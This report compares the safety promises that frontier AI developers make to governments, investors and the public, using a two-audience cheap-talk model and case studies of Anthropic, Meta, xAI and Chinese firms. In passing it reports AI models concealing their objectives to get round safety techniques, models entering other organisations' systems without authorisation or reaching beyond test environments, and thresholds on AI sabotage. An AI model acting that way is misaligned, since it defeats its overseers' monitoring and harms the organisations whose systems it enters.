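# What AI companies promise to different governments, publics and investors, and how to check it

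## What do AI companies promise, to whom, and when do two promises conflict?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (part of SpaceX) are the best-known American ones, and firms such as Mistral AI in France and Zhipu in China compete with them. Since 2023 these companies have made promises about safety to presidents, ministries, international summits and the public. They also publish documents that laws require, lobby legislators over what those laws should contain, and describe their business to investors when they sell shares. They may not tell all of these audiences the same thing.

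Within a month, Anthropic made one statement to the US government and another to investors about monitoring its models' alignment, meaning roughly whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. On 29 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", one of which is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 26 October Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment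 "may decline as a result" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic promised a president that it would monitor its models' alignment, and told investors that it might become less able to do so. Whether the two statements conflict, as they seem to, depends on what kind of statement each is and on what would have to happen for both to hold.

### The main instruments

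Eight instruments hold much of what frontier developers have told governments and investors about safety.

| Instrument | Date | Addressee | Kind of duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government and public | Voluntary promise | No dedicated enforcer |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments | Voluntary guidance, optional reporting | No dedicated enforcer |
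| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Voluntary promise | No dedicated enforcer |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission | Voluntary to sign; a route to complying with the binding AI Act | European Commission, under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | California authorities and public | Law | California's attorney general |
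| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | Indian government | Voluntary promise | No dedicated enforcer |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | US president | Voluntary promise | No dedicated enforcer |
| Securities filings | At a share sale, then regularly | Investors | Legal duty to disclose | Securities regulators and investors who sue |

A promise with "no dedicated enforcer" can still carry legal risk, because general laws against misleading customers or investors can also apply to voluntary statements. Even so, the legal risk differs widely between the rows. President Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Under the G7 process, companies are only "invited to report" on their practices, according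 to the page that carries Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

The lists of signatories overlap but differ. Seven companies made the eight White House commitments of 2023, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Sixteen signed at Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that others had joined by February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments and the 2026 White House accord. Microsoft signed only the first two. xAI signed at Seoul and at the White House in 2026, and Mistral and Zhipu signed only at Seoul. A fair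 comparison of two companies therefore has to consider that one may have made more promises. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 voluntary commitments, made over 16 months, on Anthropic's web page.

### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a statement that a company will do, or refrain from doing, something that can later be checked. Whether a statement qualifies depends mostly on whether it can be checked. The Seoul document is a good test of this definition because it contains firm sentences alongside much weaker ones.

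In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. (A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need.) This is a full commitment because it specifies who must do what by when, and anyone could look for the documents when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. Elsewhere in the text, companies promise to "work toward information sharing", which is much harder to fail at, and to set out processes they "intend to follow". The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. Such wording leaves each company more room to decide for itself whether it has kept its promises.

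The signatories also affirmed that they would build AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges". This is an aspiration, and no observation would show whether a company had honoured it.

A prediction, unlike a promise, doesn't commit the speaker to do anything, so the speaker hasn't broken a promise if the prediction turns out to be wrong. For example, in September 2026 Amodei warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

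A policy position is a view about what someone else, usually a legislature, should do. Anthropic says on its commitments page that it endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorise a national pool of computing resources for researchers. The company could contradict that position by lobbying against the bill, but this would not break a promise about its own conduct, as skipping a promised model test would.

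Companies also issue warnings. American law requires a company that offers shares to the public to disclose what could harm the investment, and each such disclosure is called a risk factor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers buyers to its risk factors section from the opening pages. When Anthropic writes there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", it is telling buyers what might go wrong even if the company does everything it has said it will do. It is not announcing a plan to cause such harm or withdrawing a promise to prevent it.

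This more or less settles whether the opening two statements conflict. Anthropic committed to monitoring alignment when it signed the accord, and its prospectus warns that monitoring may become less accurate. Both statements can hold, because a company can run its controls every day while they get worse at catching what they are meant to catch. They would conflict if Anthropic had assured the White House that its measurements were reliable and would stay so, since a warning can contradict a claim of fact. Even a warning that contradicts nothing can give the other audience a good reason to ask how the company means to keep its promise.

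The label therefore has to apply to each sentence rather than to the whole document. Anthropic's prospectus also states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its commitments page includes a good deal of text that is not a commitment. For example, Anthropic introduces a list of its risk assessment methods with the words "we may employ the following techniques", which does not commit it to using any of them. A few paragraphs later, the company states that it publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It phrases this as a description too, but outsiders can check whether the reports appear on schedule, so a comparison can reasonably treat it as a commitment.

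### Five ways for two statements to differ

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, tells the British government, "We will give your testers thirty days with every new model before we release it." Alder's other statements might contain any of five things.

If Alder promised California that it would publish a report on every serious safety incident, and made another promise covering different risks, models or places, the two promises would differ in scope without contradicting each other, and Alder could keep both. Such differences are common. The New Delhi commitments concern publishing data on how people use AI and testing models in under-represented languages, as Nolan (2026) explains in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, whereas the Seoul text concerns severe risks. A company that signed both told two governments quite different things without being inconsistent.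 People can still object to the choice of scope. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained in New Delhi that dangers from child safety to loss of control "didn't make it to the official outcome".

Anthropic has two frameworks that cover different risks. Its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Its compliance framework, written to satisfy SB 53 and other regulation, also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, but does not list automated research among its risks. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. This reasonably explains why the lists differ, but not whether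 the safeguards against biological weapons, which both documents address, are equally strict.

The next category is a strength difference, in which two statements cover the same matter but one is less strict. Alder might tell the Indian government that it "aims to give outside testers reasonable time where practical". Alder would satisfy both this statement and its promise to Britain by giving testers in both countries thirty days. The difference would matter only if thirty days became inconvenient, because only the British testers could then point to a promise of that length.

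Alder might also tell one party something that bears on another party's decisions without telling that other party. For example, it might tell a British ministry that its latest model failed a test, but not tell its customers or investors. Outsiders find such silence hard to judge, partly because some of it is legitimate. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open with the public except where this would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit, and to share the withheld detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Sometimes the whole arrangement is confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of policy advocates asks President Trump to publish a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. While such a text stays confidential,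 outsiders can't compare what companies accept under it with what they tell anyone else.

Two statements contradict each other when both are in force at the same time and they cannot both be true or both be kept. Alder would contradict itself if it told investors that its next model will go on sale on Monday when British testers had not yet seen it and the thirty-day promise still stood. One way to check for a contradiction is to list everything Alder could do that would honour the first statement, then everything it could do that would honour the second. If the two lists share nothing, the statements contradict each other. If one list falls wholly within the other, the statements differ only in strength.

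Some pairs of promises pass this test for years and then fail it. Alder could promise its users never to hand over their conversations, and promise a regulator any records it requests. Alder can keep both promises until the regulator requests conversations. It seems fairest to call such a pair a potential conflict until then, and to date the contradiction from the request.

The last category is drift, a change in a company's position over time. In 2024 Alder promises everyone thirty days; in 2026 it announces that everyone will get ten. Every audience hears the same thing each time, though people who relied on the old promise may feel just as misled. Critics who compare a 2023 pledge with a 2026 prospectus can easily mistake drift for a difference between audiences, so the dates need checking first. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, provided they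 explain the change publicly.

A promise can also change unnoticed when one statement refers to another. In its G7 report of April 2025, Anthropic answered a question about how it classifies risks by referring readers to its own commitments page. This gives both audiences the same text, but the G7 answer changes whenever the page does. In November 2024, the heading of the page's passage on managing catastrophic risk named only the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026, it also named the compliance framework, which did not exist until December 2025. A reader who follows the reference today finds a different answer from the one Anthropic gave in 2025, unless they open the archived copies Anthropic keeps on the same page.

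### Words against words, and words against deeds

All five categories compare statements with other statements. They don't show whether a company does what it said. Alder could make the same promise to every government and break it everywhere, and its statements would still be consistent. It could also promise Britain thirty days and India ten, then give both thirty, which would keep both promises even though they differ.

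At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major AI developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided that access by late April 2024. In this early example, the gap was between what the companies said and what they did, so comparing their statements to the UK and US governments would not have uncovered it. Whether the delay broke the agreement depends on what date, if any, the companies had agreed to.

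The two comparisons also require different evidence. A researcher can compare one statement with another using the documents and their dates, with close attention to the verbs, and anyone can repeat the work. Comparing a statement with what the company did requires knowing what happened inside the company, and often only the company knows that.

In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino connects these disclosures with the accord's language on models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The companies signed the accord after the disclosures, so those incidents cannot have breached it. A similar incident in October could breach it, and the earlier ones may have breached an older promise that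 was still in force when they happened.

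## Why would a company tell different audiences different things?

A regulator decides whether a company may release a product, and investors decide whether to fund it, so the company may be tempted to tell each audience whatever will get the decision it wants. Economists have worked out when this temptation can be expected to lead to dishonesty. Sociologists have a different account, in which companies adopt policies because outsiders expect them to and then carry on much as before. Some differences may also have more mundane causes, such as two laws that require different information.

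### A game with two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a simple game in which one speaker addresses two listeners. Only the speaker knows which of two states the world is in. Each listener must choose between two actions, one of which suits her in state 1 and the other in state 2. The speaker makes a claim about the state, the listeners act, and their actions affect him as well as them. His claim is "cheap talk" because making it doesn't itself leave him better or worse off, it binds nobody, and nobody can verify it.

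Suppose the speaker is Alder, the fictional developer introduced earlier. Its safeguards are weak in state 1 and strong in state 2. The regulator can delay Alder's next release or clear it, and investors can pay for better safeguards or for expansion. Delay and better safeguards are the right choices in state 1, and clearance and expansion are right in state 2. Four invented numbers, one for each audience in each state, measure how much better off Alder is when that audience acts on the truth than when it acts on the opposite belief.

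- v1 = −3. The safeguards are weak, and a delay leaves Alder 3 worse off than clearance would.
- v2 = 2. The safeguards are strong, and clearance leaves Alder 2 better off than a delay would.
- w1 = 5. The safeguards are weak, and Alder gains 5 if investors pay to improve them instead of paying for an expansion it isn't ready for.
- w2 = 1. The safeguards are strong, and Alder gains 1 if investors pay for expansion instead of improvements it doesn't need.

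Alder will be honest with the regulator in private only if v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0, and with investors in private only if w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0. In public, where both audiences hear the same statement, it will be honest only if v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

In a closed meeting with the regulator, Alder fails the test. If its safeguards are weak, admitting this leaves it 3 worse off than claiming they are strong, so it claims they are strong. It says the same if they really are strong, so the regulator learns nothing from the claim. As Farrell and Gibbons put it, she "rationally ignores what the sender says" and acts on what she already believed. The game therefore predicts that she will stop listening, not that Alder will fool her. This can hurt Alder too, because it can't convince her when its safeguards are strong.

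Now suppose Alder has to make one statement to both audiences. If the safeguards are weak, honesty loses it 3 with the regulator but gains it 5 with investors, a net gain of 2. If they are strong, honesty gains it 2 + 1 = 3. Alder tells the truth either way, so the regulator can believe it. Alder's interest in being honest with investors keeps it honest with the regulator, which is called one-sided discipline.

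If a delay did Alder more harm, so that v1 was −6, the sum for weak safeguards would be −6 + 5 = −1. Alder would then claim in public that its safeguards were strong even if they were weak, so neither audience could rely on its public claims. Investors could still learn the truth in private, but not with the regulator listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

They distinguish five cases. The table shows each one by varying only v1 and w2, with v2 fixed at 2 and w1 at 5.

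| v1 | w2 | Honest with regulator alone? | Honest with investors alone? | Honest in public? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full communication |
| −3 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | One-sided discipline |
| −6 | 1 | No | Yes | No | Subversion |
| −3 | −1 | No | No | Yes | Mutual discipline |
| −6 | −1 | No | No | No | No communication |

Mutual discipline is the surprising case. When w2 is −1, Alder would like investors to pay for better safeguards even if it doesn't need them. It would always claim to be weak if it spoke only to investors, and strong if it spoke only to the regulator. When it speaks to both at once, these incentives conflict, and Alder does best by telling the truth. A developer that wants investors to think its AI is powerful and regulators to think it is tame might be in a similar position.

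Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker who can choose where to speak to go public in the mutual discipline case. In the subversion case, they expect him to tell one audience the truth in private and leave the other uninformed. Someone looking for strategic inconsistency should therefore look hardest at closed briefings, especially where a regulator's decision could seriously harm the company. A prospectus is public, so regulators can read it too. A company that publishes conflicting accounts for investors and regulators can gain from this only if each audience reads only its own document.

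### How well the game describes real speakers

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play the game for money. The speaker saw the result of a coin toss and sent a message to the listeners, who then chose their actions. With one listener whose interests opposed theirs, speakers told the truth 72% of the time. The theory predicts 50%, no better than chance. When a second, friendlier listener heard the same message and mattered more to the speaker, honesty rose to 92%. In the subversion game, adding a hostile listener cut honesty from 97% to 80%. Both changes went in the predicted direction, although the students lied less than the theory predicts.

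The listeners did worse. In the one-sided discipline game, the listener with opposed interests acted on the message only 17% of the time, even though it was nearly always true. She seems to have focused on her own conflict with the speaker and forgotten that the other listener gave him a reason to tell the truth. Listeners tended to make fewer such mistakes with practice. If regulators make the same mistake, they may dismiss a public safety statement that they have good reason to believe. However, executives and officials know each other far better than the students did, and they have much more at stake than the students' $30 or so.

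The game also leaves out partial disclosure. With only two states, a speaker reveals either everything or nothing, whereas a company can reveal that its safeguards are "adequate" and keep the details to itself. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the state lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. They give each listener a bias, which is the gap between the action she would choose if she knew the state and the one the speaker wants her to choose. In public, the speaker behaves as though he faced one listener with the average bias. If the biases are 0 and ½, he can tell the first listener everything in private, but in public the average of ¼ is too large for him to tell anyone anything. If they are −½ and ½, the average is zero, so he can be fully honest in public although he could tell neither listener anything in private. In many cases between these extremes,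 the speaker tells each audience part of the truth. His statements to them would then differ mostly in how strong they are or what they omit, and would less often contradict each other.

In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) found that when there are three possible states of the world, a speaker may be able to tell each of two listeners something true in private, yet be unable to say anything credible to both together. This cannot happen with only two states. Her example is a man seeking money from two sponsors who share his aim but disagree completely about how to pursue it.

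A company's statements also often have direct consequences for it. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company choosing between accounting methods. It would like the stock market to see high profits and the tax authority to see low ones, but its tax bill depends directly on the figure it reports, so their model doesn't cover the report. The model doesn't cover securities filings either, because a company can be liable for misleading investors in one.

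They also leave out reputation, but both reputation and penalties can be added to the numbers. Suppose that whenever Alder passes off weak safeguards as strong, it has a one in ten chance of being found out and losing 40. It then loses 4 on average by lying. If it loses 3 by being honest, v1 becomes −3 + 4 = 1, and Alder will be honest with the regulator even in private. If it loses 6 by being honest, v1 becomes −2, and Alder will still lie in private but be honest in public. A modest penalty could therefore do the most good where a company has to make a single statement to everyone.

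My main reservation about using the game on real companies would apply to any theory of this kind: outsiders can't observe the four numbers.

Someone could make almost any pair of statements look strategic by choosing the numbers after the fact, so showing that a company acted strategically requires separate evidence of what it stood to gain from each audience.

### Policies adopted for show

In the game, a single decision-maker chooses every message. Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt departments, programmes and written rules because society regards them as proper. An organisation that lacks them looks negligent to insurers, courts and its own workers. A no-smoking sign, for example, helps protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

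These rules can get in the way of the work, and different outsiders can expect incompatible things. Strict enforcement would put every conflict on record, so organisations tend to keep their formal policies while letting actual practice differ from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, leave decisions to professionals and avoid inspecting work closely. Outsiders often go along with this, as when an accrediting agency accepts credentials without checking what is behind them.

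The theory of decoupling is mainly about gaps between what organisations say and what they do, but Meyer and Rowan argue that the parts of the formal structure also become disconnected from each other. A developer might adopt a testing policy because participants at a summit asked for one and an incident procedure because a state required it, without anyone checking that the two fit together. This can happen without anyone lying, and Meyer and Rowan describe the good faith that holds such organisations together as "in no way fraudulent", since staff may work hard behind the scenes to make things run.

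The theory usually assumes that governments asking for a policy want it carried out. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question that assumption in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* If a government mainly wanted a signing ceremony, a company that gave it a vague promise did not deceive it, though members of the public who took the promise seriously might still feel misled.

Decoupling and strategic inconsistency should produce different patterns. A strategic company varies its message according to how each audience can help or harm it. Under decoupling, companies in the same industry adopt similar policies, but their practices vary widely. If companies had nearly identical safety frameworks but did very different amounts of testing under them, that would suggest decoupling. Researchers would need evidence from inside the companies to compare the testing.

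### Innocent explanations

A company may tell different audiences different things because the law requires different disclosures. A safety law requires a developer to say what it does about severe risks, while securities law requires it to say what could harm the investment, so even an honest company's statements will differ in content and tone. A researcher can test this explanation by checking a point that both laws cover, such as whether the company tests for biological weapons risks before release. If the laws explain the difference, the company's statements on that point should agree. Rivals subject to the same two laws should also show much the same gap between their documents. If they don't, the laws are probably not the cause.

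Documents can also differ because lawyers write some and not others. A company can be liable for leaving a danger out of a filing, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, however remote. Staff writing a blog post about safety have no such reason. If legal caution explains the safety warnings in a filing, the filing should also contain warnings about competitors, lawsuits and staff departures, and other companies' filings should contain similar ones. Such warnings are mostly about what could happen. If Alder told investors that its safeguards had failed a particular test last month, and told the regulator that they had passed, legal caution would not explain the difference.

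Some facts are confidential for good reasons. A detailed account of how testers got round a safeguard could help others do the same, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to share such details only with trusted parties. Private messages can also make a company more informative overall. Goltsman and Pavlov find that a speaker can often convey more by combining public and private messages than by using either alone, because the public statement commits the speaker while the private ones leave room to add what suits each listener.

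If secrecy is the real reason for a gap, Alder should be able to say that it is withholding something and name the kind of body that has seen it. It should also publish more once the danger has passed, for instance after it has repaired the safeguard. It would be suspicious if Alder published detailed results for the tests it passed and cited security for the rest without admitting that it had failed them, since the bare fact of a failure does little to help an attacker.

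The remaining explanation is that departments don't coordinate, and there is direct evidence for this from other industries. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines why some of 17 multinational companies carried out their social responsibility policies and others didn't. It draws on 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders, such as campaigners and regulators. Three companies were "faking it". Outsiders couldn't easily see what these companies did, and the companies' managers tended to value the policy as a way to reduce risk. Staff in communications or corporate relations were in charge of it.

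Three other companies, two of them high-tech, were "muddling through". Outsiders and managers each disagreed among themselves about what the company should do, and regional or business units acted independently. This happened even where outsiders could see that the company wasn't carrying out its policy, so the purpose can't have been concealment.

These two patterns accounted for only 58% of the decoupling by the study's own measure, and the study compared policies with practice, not statements with each other. Frontier developers also seem to meet conditions for both patterns, since their audiences want different things and outsiders see little of what happens inside them. But Crilly and colleagues do suggest looking at where the people responsible for a commitment work and whether managers in different offices describe it the same way.

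Differences that favour the company are weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy than they may seem. Careless differences should sometimes embarrass the company, but each department has its own audience to please. Alder's policy staff may reassure the regulator while its finance staff reassure investors, and both messages will make the company look good without anyone having planned the difference.

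The company's response once somebody points out the difference is more telling. If Alder's British office promised testers thirty days and its finance staff, unaware of this, announced an earlier release, its executives can correct one of the statements as soon as they see both. If they leave both uncorrected, they have chosen the inconsistency, even if it began as a mistake.

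## Do companies promise different governments different things?

Governments have asked frontier developers for different things, so the companies' answers differ even when nobody is being evasive. The harder cases are when a company accepts a request from one government that it turned down from another, or promises two governments different things on the same subject.

### Who signed what

The table below compares eleven companies on five pledges. The UK government named the first 16 Seoul signatories, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatories of the EU Code. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing on the Indian summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists companies that signed there, and Mascellino names the six that signed the accord.

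| Company | White House 2023 (first seven) | Seoul 2024 (first 16) | EU Code | New Delhi 2026 | White House accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
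| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Not named | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Not listed | Not named | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | Not listed | Not named | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not listed | Not named | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all five. The gaps in the other rows have different explanations. Meta refused to sign the EU Code. xAI had launched publicly less than two weeks before the White House announced the 2023 commitments. Mistral and Zhipu may not have been invited to sign the 2026 accord. "Not named" is weaker evidence than "no" because The Asia Group introduces its New Delhi list with "including", so it may be incomplete. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* has a shorter list that confirms Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

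Companies that sign the same code can also take on different duties. The EU Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, so OpenAI took on more by signing than a small start-up did. In the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office, which oversees the Code, accepts that signatories may need time after signing to comply, for instance to put cybersecurity measures in place.

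Even the number of signatories changes. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* appeared shortly before the Act's obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's page lists 21 full signatories plus xAI. Anyone compiling a table like this one should keep a dated copy of each list.

Surprisingly, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). It isn't clear why their companies didn't sign. They don't seem to object to pledges in general, or to pledges to Trump, since six months earlier both had promised him that their new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic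 Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

That electricity pledge also shows that a company can make a similar promise without signing. The White House's list of signatories names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Yet Anthropic says on its commitments page that it will cover any increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause for consumers, and that it pays for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them. The promises differ slightly, in a way a household might not notice, because the signatories pledged to prevent price increases and Anthropic promises to pay for them.

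### Meta and xAI in Brussels

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to show in other ways that they comply, without the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

Fourteen months later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main author of the White House accord. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, according to the Semafor and Politico reports that Stan relays. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the lunch, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. Zuckerberg told reporters he saw the accord as a first step the whole industry could agree on.

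Meta refused a safety code in Europe and drafted one in America, but it didn't contradict itself, because it never promised Europe the opposite of what it promised Trump. The American accord sets no penalties or deadlines, and a company can consistently favour outside audits while opposing rules that a regulator enforces. The accord also asked less of the companies than it might seem to, since the six signatories had already adopted several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

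Still, Meta's stated reason is too general to explain the difference. If safety rules restrict innovation, so might the outside auditor and board committee that the accord calls for. To explain why it accepted the accord but not the Code, Meta would have to name the measures in the Code that it considers harmful. Until it does, the comparison shows that Meta has made a stronger commitment to the US government than to the EU. The US government has Meta's voluntary promise about how it will check its safety controls, while the EU has only what the law compels.

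xAI was more specific. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that the company would sign that chapter alone. xAI said that the Code's other parts would do serious harm to innovation and that its copyright rules went too far, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. This is a plain scope difference, and xAI announced it openly. The company has to show by some other route that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

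When Anthropic announced that it would sign the whole Code, it said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It also told European readers that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU's economy by the mid-2030s. Five months later, when Anthropic explained its support for California's SB 53, it again praised transparency and flexibility, but it left out the economic estimate and stressed that the law spared smaller companies. Anthropic gave each audience the argument most likely to appeal to it, but neither argument changed what the company had agreed to do.

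### Chinese companies at home and abroad

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at Seoul, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added several more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

By then many Chinese developers had made a similar promise at home. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a state-run research academy, published safety commitments from 17 companies. These included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which says the text closely matches the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek has therefore made safety commitments, though its row in the table may suggest otherwise.

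The Chinese and Seoul commitments may match on some clauses but not others. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, summarises the Chinese text as covering risk management teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. The summary doesn't mention the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks cannot be kept below a set limit. The summary may simply have left this clause out, so the original needs checking. If the clause is missing there too, a company that signed both documents has made a stronger promise to the British and South Korean governments than to its own industry body.

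A newer document, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, comes from a network of Chinese AI institutions and has parallel Chinese and English texts. In the Chinese text, the members say they will treat the commitments as a code of conduct and accept supervision from all parts of society. They describe this as industry self-regulation, much as Trump described the White House accord. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise about one in English may correspond to a promise about either in Chinese.

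### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework list different risks, and the structure of the voluntary one helps to explain why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
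- A model can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whose skills a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on AI systems so much, and give them so much access, that sabotage by those systems could make a global catastrophe substantially more likely.
- AI can do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly to twice its earlier pace.

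For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important and will deal with any further legal requirements in other documents, so the difference is one of scope, and Anthropic has disclosed it.

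Even the phrase "catastrophic risk" means different things in Anthropic's policy and in California's SB 53. Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it isn't adopting any legal definition. SB 53 sets a far lower bar, at an incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but not under Anthropic's policy.

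Anthropic seems to have expanded its compliance framework since publishing it. The list of risks in the December 2025 announcement did not include harmful manipulation, but by July 2026 the list on the company's commitments page did. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, whereas the safety chapter of the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. Anthropic probably made the addition because of the EU Code. If so, Californians can now read about safeguards that SB 53 does not require.

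Anthropic proposed a narrower list to the US Congress. Its December announcement recommends a federal law requiring developers to explain how they manage "serious risks", and it names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned autonomous models. It doesn't name cyberattacks, which Anthropic's own compliance framework already covered. The recommendation is a policy position, so Anthropic doesn't break a promise by doing more than it asks Congress to require.

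On risks that both documents cover, the strength of the promises matters more, and the voluntary policy isn't always clear about it. In a footnote, Anthropic describes its plans for each threshold as a summary of "commitments" from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents. These include the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments", according to the introduction. A sentence that begins "We will" may therefore be a commitment or a goal, and a reader has to trace it to its source to find out which. For example, under the automated research threshold, Anthropic says that it will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

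Anthropic also describes outside review differently in two documents for the same public. In the policy's introduction, it says it will "aim to subject" its risk reports to review by independent outsiders. On its commitments page, it says the reports are "subject to review by independent external parties", without the word "aim". In the White House accord, it accepted that an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether its controls work. Reviewing a report is different from testing the controls it describes, so the accord differs from the other two documents in scope as well as strength.

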